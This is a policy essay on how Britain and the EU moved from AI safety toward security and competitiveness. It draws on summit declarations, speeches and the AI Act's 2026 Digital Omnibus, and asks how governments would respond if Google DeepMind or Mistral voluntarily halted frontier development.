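# Britain and Europe's turn from AI safety to security and competitiveness, and how they would receive a developer's halt

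## The governments, the developers and the question of a halt

Britain and the European Union were among the first public authorities to treat advanced artificial intelligence as a safety problem. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, gathered world leaders at Bletchley Park and announced a state institute to test AI models. A month later the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. Over the next three years both shifted their emphasis towards national security, economic growth and independence from foreign technology. Fear of losing control of AI became a major issue in British politics again in November 2026, four months after Andy Burnham became prime minister.

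The AI developers Google DeepMind and Mistral are based in London and Paris. If either decided that building more capable models had become too dangerous and stopped, the British or French government would have to take a position, which no European government has yet had to do.

### Frontier models and reasons to stop building them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. "General" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long office tasks. A developer trains such a model by running huge amounts of data through a neural network on specialised chips, often for months, and then decides whether to release it. The developer can halt either the training or the release.

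One reason to stop is that AI now does much of the work of building AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published by the British testing body on 30 November 2026, describes software agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities. Better models speed up the research that produces the next models. If this happens quickly enough, new abilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or tested safeguards against them. A developer might then stop to let the safety work catch up. The institute hedges this and lists reasons why progress could slow as well as accelerate. It hedges less about the safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods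 and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

A developer may also find that a finished model is dangerous in the wrong hands. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic judged this to be true of its model Mythos, which could find software flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected users.

### Safety, security and competitiveness

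Politicians often run together three aims that a halt would pull apart.

Safety means preventing harm from AI systems themselves, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. The institute's letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026 is about safety. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute called itself highly uncertain but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

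Security means defending against hostile people and states that use AI. In *AI cyber threats*, an April 2026 letter to business leaders, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) said that new models could do hacking work that once took rare expertise. They treated the danger as coming from attackers who use the model as a tool.

Competitiveness means building a strong domestic AI industry. It increasingly includes sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a state can use without depending on foreign companies. MLex reported that a cross-party committee of British MPs concluded from recent American restrictions on advanced models that even allies could cut off Britain's access.

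The same government usually includes ministers with different priorities, who would see a halt differently. One who cares mainly about safety has reason to welcome it. One who cares mainly about security may worry that attackers will go on improving while defenders wait for better tools, and one who cares mainly about industry will see a national champion stop advancing.

### The two host governments

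A host government is the government of the country where a developer has its main research base, whoever owns the company. Google DeepMind's host government is Britain's, and Mistral's is France's.

Britain has an institute that tests AI models but no AI statute. The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even these executives. Ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, though Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that year that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. By December 2025 its staff had evaluated more than 30 leading models, as techUK's *UK AI Security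 Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) noted. Some of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its public release, and it has depended on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Burnham was asked about the report in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

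Britain has no single AI law and relies instead on existing rules for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, has said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In practice, the duties fall more on the bank or hospital that uses a model than on the laboratory that trains it. A developer's halt would happen at the laboratory stage, which British law barely regulates.

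Ministers have given two reasons for leaving things as they are. They want an international agreement first, and hope to get one through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, added in December 2026 that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed its own AI law (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, 2026). But in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the clause as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

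The French government makes its own decisions about public investment, procurement, defence contracts and diplomacy, and since early 2025 it has had its own AI evaluation institute, INESIA. The EU sets the rules for the models themselves. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission enforces those duties, and the July 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's rules for sensitive uses such as hiring did not change this division of responsibilities. So if Mistral stopped, the French government could offer or withdraw money, but it could not change the company's main legal duties by itself.

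### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its Californian research group, in 2023. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026. That day, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair and keep working from London. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, would run Gemini and frontier research and report to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Nobody took over Hassabis's title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Google confirmed to Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions,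 according to T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*.

Kavukcuoglu works in California. Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* reported in June 2025 that he was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and oversight of Gemini went with him, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. The hands-on work on Gemini is probably spread across several sites, since Google DeepMind's recruitment page *Finding humour in AI* lists ten locations, including London, the Bay Area, Zurich and Tokyo.

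Employees and the company disagree about what the change means. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three anonymous engineers described power moving from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can keep its researchers in one city and make its decisions in another. The reporting lines support the engineers' account on the narrower question of who could stop Gemini.

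That weakens Britain's position as host. Hassabis could argue for a halt from London, and London researchers could refuse to work. Some of them are already running a union campaign, prompted by Google's defence contracts. But a staff walkout is not a decision by the developer, and Alphabet could continue the work at its other sites. Stopping Gemini would almost certainly need the consent of Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, who are both in California and closer to Washington than to London. The prime minister spoke to Hassabis and Dario Amodei in late November, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), but only Amodei, the head of Anthropic, runs his company.

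Google's competitive position matters too, because people may suspect that a company that stops while it is behind is presenting its failure as a principled choice. In August 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's best released model below those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Google has since released Gemini 4 and is back among the leaders, so this suspicion would be less credible now than in the summer.

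### Mistral

Mistral is a much simpler case. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, founded it in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Meta. It has no parent company, but ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, became its largest shareholder in September 2025. Mistral releases many of its models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. Its managers could decide in Paris to halt, though they would have to answer to their investors.

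Mistral's models trail those of the leading laboratories. The developers that Artificial Analysis placed ahead of Google in August 2026 did not include Mistral. On a strict definition its models are not frontier models, but Mistral matters here because it is the EU's best-known attempt to build them. If it stopped, the world's most capable models would advance at about the same speed, so France would lose a lot of independence and gain little safety. The trade-off is different for Google DeepMind, because a real halt there would remove one of the few companies at the front.

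### What counts as a halt

A halt is a developer's decision to stop training or releasing more capable models for a time, for safety reasons and without an order from anyone. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, but this was a delay rather than a halt, because engineers blamed neglect of its coding abilities.

In public debate the word covers four different things:

- **Stopping training.** The company ends, or never starts, the work that would produce a more capable model. This goes deepest, because the dangerous model never exists. It is also hard to verify, since training takes place inside the company's own data centres or rented ones.
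- **Withholding a release.** The model exists but the public cannot use it. Mythos is the standard example, and Wiggin, a law firm, notes that the British institute was among the selected users. The developer can still use the model internally, even to build its successor, so this does little about AI that speeds up AI research.
- **A conditional pause.** The company promises to stop if its rivals do. Until they agree, nothing stops, and each company can point to the others.
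- **A coordinated slowdown.** Several developers agree to move more slowly together. The heads of several American companies called for this in September 2026 under the slogan "Pacing the Frontier", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported.

A developer halts when it chooses to stop training or withhold a release for safety reasons. A conditional pause becomes a halt only when the company actually stops. A coordinated slowdown reduces the pace of development but does not have to involve any company halting. A minister who praises a slowdown that includes American and Chinese companies has therefore said nothing about a British company that stops alone.

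### Five possible responses

A host government could respond to a halt in five ways, and could combine some of them.

- **Endorse it.** Ministers say that the developer was right, and perhaps offer help, such as state researchers to work on the safety problem.
- **Stay neutral.** Ministers call it a commercial decision. From outside this is hard to tell apart from private pressure.
- **Press for resumption.** The government asks the company to start again, or makes contracts and support depend on it.
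- **Move support to a rival.** Money, computing capacity and public contracts go to a company that is still building. Neither host has a second domestic developer of the same standing, so the rival might well be foreign, which would undercut the aim of independence.
- **Turn the halt into a rule for all.** The government tries to bind the developer's competitors to the same limit, by law at home or by agreement abroad. The developer then no longer pays for its caution alone.

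### Main events, and the evidence available

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, Google and Mistral join other companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below set thresholds |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | France hosts an AI summit in Paris; Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
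| April 2026 | Anthropic holds Mythos back from general release; British ministers warn businesses about AI-enabled attacks |
| July 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act and postpones its high-risk rules; Burnham takes office |
| August 2026 | Hassabis becomes chair of Google DeepMind; Kavukcuoglu takes over daily leadership |
| September 2026 | The heads of several American developers call for a slowdown |
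| October 2026 | The British government proposes powers to inspect and test AI companies |
| November 2026 | Burnham tells MPs that humans must stay in control of AI |

No British or European frontier developer has halted, so there is only indirect evidence of how a host government would respond. Speeches and summit declarations record what governments say they value, while laws, budgets and the work of the British institute show what they have enacted and funded. Formal models of technology races predict how a government should behave if it fears falling behind. Surveys of the public and of politicians indicate how much support a halt would have. The closest evidence is the reaction to the slowdown call of September 2026, which governments had to answer at the time. But Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats the call as a matter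 between the United States and China, and the companies behind it were proposing to slow down together. A European government whose one leading developer had stopped alone would face different pressures.

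## What summit declarations and speeches show

Summit declarations and speeches are the most plentiful evidence of how a host government might treat a developer's halt, but they are also the easiest to over-read, because they don't set budgets or bind ministers in a crisis. Diplomats negotiate a declaration, but the country hosting the summit drafts it, so the text reflects the host's priorities and what the other governments were willing to sign. A speech shows what a politician wanted a particular audience to hear.

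Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a joint text, so the wording can be compared over time.

### From catastrophic harm to voluntary principles

The first summit's declaration contained the strongest warning. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The risks they listed included deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. They placed a special responsibility on the companies building frontier models, but promised only to study the risks together, develop national policies and meet again. On the summit's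 second day, a smaller group of leaders and ten companies, including Google DeepMind and Mistral, agreed in *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) that governments and developers should work together.

Six months later in Seoul, leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which contains no warning of catastrophe. In a separate statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, ministers kept more of the Bletchley tone and called it imperative to guard against the full range of AI risks, including those from frontier models.

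The most important result of the Seoul summit was a set of promises by companies. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, developers including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI promised to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks of their frontier systems tolerable. They and Mistral also promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, which is the closest any of the summits came to discussing a halt.

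*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments also agreed in Seoul that states should next define risk thresholds and decide how to respond to each. The joint texts from Paris and Delhi contain no agreed thresholds, which would have given a host government a standard, fixed in advance, for judging whether a developer was right to stop.

The Paris signatories directly named only one risk, to "information integrity". They prioritized wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainable development. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' commitments, but did not renew or extend those commitments.

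The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted the earlier summits' stress on frontier risks with India's interest in using AI for development. Nolan (2026) noted in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit was also the first of the series in the Global South.

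| Joint text | Signatories | Britain | France | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

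Some of these numbers depend on the date and the document. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations for the Delhi declaration.

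More countries joined the summit declarations as the texts became less substantive. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the Delhi text, and a text acceptable to all four was unlikely to contain strong commitments.

### Counting the words

Word counts show the same decline in the language of safety. The figures below are uses per thousand words in each summit's joint text (the leaders' text for Seoul). They cover the body and its internal headings, but not the title or list of signatories. "Pro-innovation" counts as a use of "innovation", but "safe", "secure" and "cybersecurity" do not count towards "safety" or "security".

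| Joint text | Length in words (approx.) | Safety | Security | Innovation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Seoul | 682 | 11.7 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Paris | 796 | 5.0 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Delhi | 916 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Because these texts are short, most of the differences mean little. One more use of a word in the Seoul declaration would raise that word's rate by about 1.5. But the fall in the use of "safety" is too large to dismiss. The signatories used the word twelve times at Bletchley, eight in Seoul, four in Paris and never in Delhi. Two of the four uses in Paris are in a sentence praising the earlier summits.

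"Innovation" became more common after Bletchley and then stayed roughly level. "Security" and "growth" rarely appear, and the Bletchley text uses "security" only in the phrase "food security". The joint texts therefore support only half of the usual account of a turn from safety to security and competitiveness. Safety did recede, but access and development replaced it in these documents. This is not very surprising, because 87 countries cannot jointly promise to outcompete one another. Governments make that kind of promise to their own voters and investors, so it appears in speeches.

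*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) systematically studies how the language changed, using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of texts for the interests and power relations behind them. It describes a move "from safety to action" that was hinted at in Seoul, where innovation was added to the agenda, and became plain in Paris. The word count fits that sequence reasonably well, although "safety" appeared most often in Seoul. But the study is about the heads of AI companies and treats the summits mainly as background, so it is better evidence about the climate in which ministers spoke than about the ministers themselves.

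### The Paris summit

The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists a week of planned events. A scientific conference was scheduled for 6 and 7 February 2025, followed by a weekend on culture. Companies, researchers and civil society were to attend a forum at the Grand Palais on 10 February, and heads of state and government were to meet there the next day. Also on 11 February, businesses and investors were to meet at Station F, a start-up campus, while 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists rehearsed their response to cyber crises involving AI.

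Preparatory work for the Paris summit was divided into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was only part of the trust track, though the track's organisers called safety and security central to it. They planned to work on malicious uses and to review the commitments companies had made. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which looks ahead to Paris, recommends that the summits keep the governance of advanced AI as their only theme or at least as a core track.

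Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the summit, spoke openly about the change of subject to the French parliament's foreign affairs committee on 5 February. She said the summit aimed to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education, and had a clear economic goal of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. In the same parliamentary record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, roughly divided opinion into techno-optimists and "alarmists" who stress existential risk. A company that stopped work for fear of losing control of its models would probably have to argue that it was not alarmist.

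The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific account of the dangers written by more than 90 experts, came out in January, in time for the Paris summit. In a foreword, the British and French governments presented it as the foundation for the summit's discussions and declared that "safety brings trust!" The statement that leaders signed the following month does not mention it. The Delhi declaration does not mention the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), either, although the British minister for AI had expected the Delhi summit to showcase it. The minister's foreword to that edition ends with the hope that AI will deliver "security, opportunity and growth", and uses the word "safety" only in the report's title.

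Emmanuel Macron, the French president, closed the first day with a speech to ministers, entrepreneurs and investors. *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) was largely a sales pitch. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment and offered data centres France's surplus nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". He said European companies should buy European, as Peugeot and Citroën had just done by signing an agreement with Mistral. He also said Europe was too slow and had to simplify its rules. Data centre projects would be run like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a firm deadline, shorter procedures and one person in charge. Macron promised to keep protecting copyright and children, and left "smart regulation" for the leaders' session the next day. The speech did not touch on AI safety.

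Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, addressed the leaders on 11 February. She called Paris the third summit on AI safety and said that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She took this forecast as a reason for Europe to hurry rather than slow down. She said that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was "still up for grabs" (Reuters, *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*).

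DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded from such remarks that competition had replaced safety as the main concern of EU leaders. This fairly describes what they stressed that week, but it is weaker as a prediction, because Macron was speaking to people who might build data centres in France and had good reason to talk about electricity.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, gave the bluntest speech. He opened by saying that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, the Spectator's transcript). He went on to say that the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that heavy regulation could cripple the industry (*JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to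 Europe*, Los Angeles Times, 2025).

Vance said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window". The Daily Signal's *Vance outlines open forward looking AI agenda* (2025) includes this qualification, but most summaries of the speech omit it. His main example of bad European law was the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and has little to do with frontier models. Still, any European minister in the hall could guess that Washington would have disapproved of a government that applauded a halt.

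The summit ended with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Reports disagree about how many countries signed it. The Élysée's first release (2025) numbered 58 countries but listed Estonia twice, so the real figure that day was 57. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported that the president's office said others might still join. The later official list, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, adds Cambodia and has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than the official list.

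### Why Britain did not sign

Britain, which had started the series of summits, did not sign the statement. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the harder questions that AI raises for national security. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest.

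Both objections fit the document. On governance, the signatories called for "a global reflection" and reaffirmed processes already under way at the United Nations. They did not use the word "security". A footnote in the Élysée's release limited the statement to civil uses of AI, which ruled out military questions. Britain had little ground to object to this limit, since the same footnote described it as the practice of earlier summits. But at Bletchley the signatories had at least named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The national security objection also fits the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, which the British government announced in Munich three days later.

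Some critics thought that Britain had simply followed Washington. The government denied it, and CSIS concluded that the two countries had very different reasons for declining to sign. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that the United States gave no official reason, which makes the comparison hard to check. The article also cited Starmer's statement in January that Britain would go its own way on AI, testing and understanding the technology before regulating it.

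When the French foreign affairs committee reviewed the summit on 18 March, its acting chair, Laetitia Saint-Paul, offered the theory that the Americans wanted to keep their lead no matter what, while the British wanted room to advance. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, gave a milder account, according to the record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). She said that Britain had been heavily involved in the preparatory work and that France still hoped to win it over. Britain could have found the final draft disappointing, or it could have changed its mind after seeing where the Americans stood.

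The critics' best evidence is the Delhi declaration, which Britain signed a year after Paris. It offers less on governance than the French text and nothing on national security, so if those two objections had been decisive in 2025, Britain should have refused again in 2026. This time the United States signed as well. There are innocent explanations, since an entirely voluntary text binds no one and Britain may not have wanted a quarrel with India. The change suggests that Britain's decision to sign depends partly on who else is signing, though it doesn't prove that Britain took instructions in Paris. A prime minister deciding whether to endorse a halt would probably look to Washington too.

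### The French case

The French organisers argued that a summit about investment and public benefit was still about making AI trustworthy. They reasoned that Bletchley had begun to build a scientific consensus on the risks, so the next job was to produce technical solutions and common standards. Only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none, so they thought a summit confined to frontier developers and their governments would have left out most of the people whom AI affects. They also thought a few private companies already controlled too much of the technology, and considered this a danger in its own right.

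Chappaz made a similar argument to the committee in March. She said that AI would change too much to be left to a few large firms, and that the summit had launched a foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition to reduce the technology's environmental impact. France could also cite INESIA, which the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) presented as a way to create trust.

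The argument is partly reasonable. Concentration of power, job losses and energy use are real problems, and the crisis exercise and the trust track show that the organisers were still considering attackers. It is weaker on severe risks from the models themselves. The organisers had planned to review the companies' safety commitments, but the leaders only took note of them. Bouverot had earlier called for a World AI Organisation to set binding standards and audit against them, but the final statement created nothing binding.

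In her opening remarks in March, Chappaz spoke at length about cyberattacks, foreign interference and the need to catch up with the United States and China, but did not raise loss of control. She wanted the AI Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to be applied in a way that favoured innovation. She called Mistral a national champion and said that France had to design AI, not just consume or regulate it.

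A halt at Mistral would conflict with nearly all of this. The company could best defend it by citing the promise it made in Seoul, which France and the other Paris signatories noted and never disowned.

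## What the European Union changed in the AI Act

Amending an EU law takes a majority in the European Parliament and the consent of most national governments. The AI Act is therefore better evidence of European priorities than anything the leaders said in Paris. The July 2026 amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for sensitive uses by 16 months but kept the original dates of the rules for companies that build frontier models. On 2 August 2026, six days after the postponement took effect, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for those companies.

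### How the Act works

The Act classifies AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices outright, including exploiting vulnerable people and scoring citizens in ways that threaten their rights. It also defines two kinds of high-risk system. Stand-alone systems do sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Embedded systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. Before selling either kind, a company must manage the risks, check the training data, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it.

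Lighter transparency duties cover many other systems. Chatbot companies must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the drafters wrote separate rules for it. Its provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, because such models could do harm on a large scale. This category includes models above the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission can add others.

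The Act covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based, as the law firm Cooley notes. Google must therefore follow it to offer Gemini in Paris or Berlin, even though Britain has left the EU.

### Who wanted a delay

France and Germany had doubts about the frontier rules from the start. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, they joined Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of binding law for general-purpose models. Both had young developers to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The binding rules stayed in the Act.

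Critics relied mainly on a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. The report estimated that Europe needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year and attributed part of the continent's weakness in technology to regulation. One of its examples was the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models, which Draghi saw as restricting companies in advance to avert possible harm. In a speech in September 2025, he said that the new code of practice had clarified developers' responsibilities, and asked instead for a pause in the high-risk rules.

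Companies made the broadest demand. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European firms signed a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. Arthur Mensch signed for Mistral, alongside the heads of Airbus and ASML. They wanted the delay to cover both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start within weeks. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause. Mistral announced soon afterwards that it would sign the voluntary code for general-purpose models, although in the letter it had asked for the safety rules on its own models to start later.

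The strongest practical argument for delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. A standard explains how to test a system for qualities such as accuracy or bias, and a company that follows it can presume that it is complying with the law. The European standards bodies were running late, so a maker of hiring software would have had to guess what would satisfy the law. Many national governments were late too. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. Even strong supporters of the high-risk rules could have doubted that anyone was ready to apply them.

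On 18 November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany backed a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Neither the two governments nor Draghi in his speech repeated the companies' demand for a pause in the frontier rules. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, was for an omnibus, an EU law that amends several others at once. It tied the new dates to the missing standards. Rules for stand-alone AI systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were ready, and rules for AI in products would start after twelve months. Each set of rules also had a final start date in case the standards or guidance took too long. Parliament and the member states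 dropped the condition and kept the final dates, which gave companies certainty and the longest delay the Commission had offered.

Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026, but Mondaq reports that they were still arguing over AI in regulated products. They reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote on 16 June, and the member states approved the law on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk rules would have begun.

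| Subject | AI Act as passed in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original banned practices | From 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | From 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; otherwise unchanged |
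| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Equivalent rules to go into machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Sexual images of real people without consent; child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that produce them, from 2 December 2026 |
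| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Simplified paperwork | Small and medium-sized firms | Also "small mid-caps" |
| National test schemes for new AI | One per country by 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |

For stand-alone systems, the effective delay is longer than 16 months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the rules take effect, until their makers significantly change the design. Once one unit has been sold, the exemption also covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The 2024 Act contained a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies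 16 more months to qualify.

Machinery makers won the largest exemption. They had complained of having to satisfy two laws at once, and will now mostly follow the EU's machinery regulation instead of the AI Act. The Commission must add safety requirements for AI to that regulation by August 2028. If it does so on time, the protection will move from one law to the other. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger someone.

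The relief for smaller firms covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They may use simpler forms, and they face lower maximum fines for breaking many of the Act's rules. Neither concession changes the duties of frontier model providers, whose fines come under a separate article.

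The Omnibus also made the law stricter in places, adding new bans after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared on X. A provider now breaks the AI Act if its system exists to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

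Lawmakers gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. These powers cover products such as Mistral's chatbot, so the Omnibus moved some authority over Mistral from the French state to Brussels. French regulators keep a role in areas such as policing and finance.

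### The rules for frontier developers

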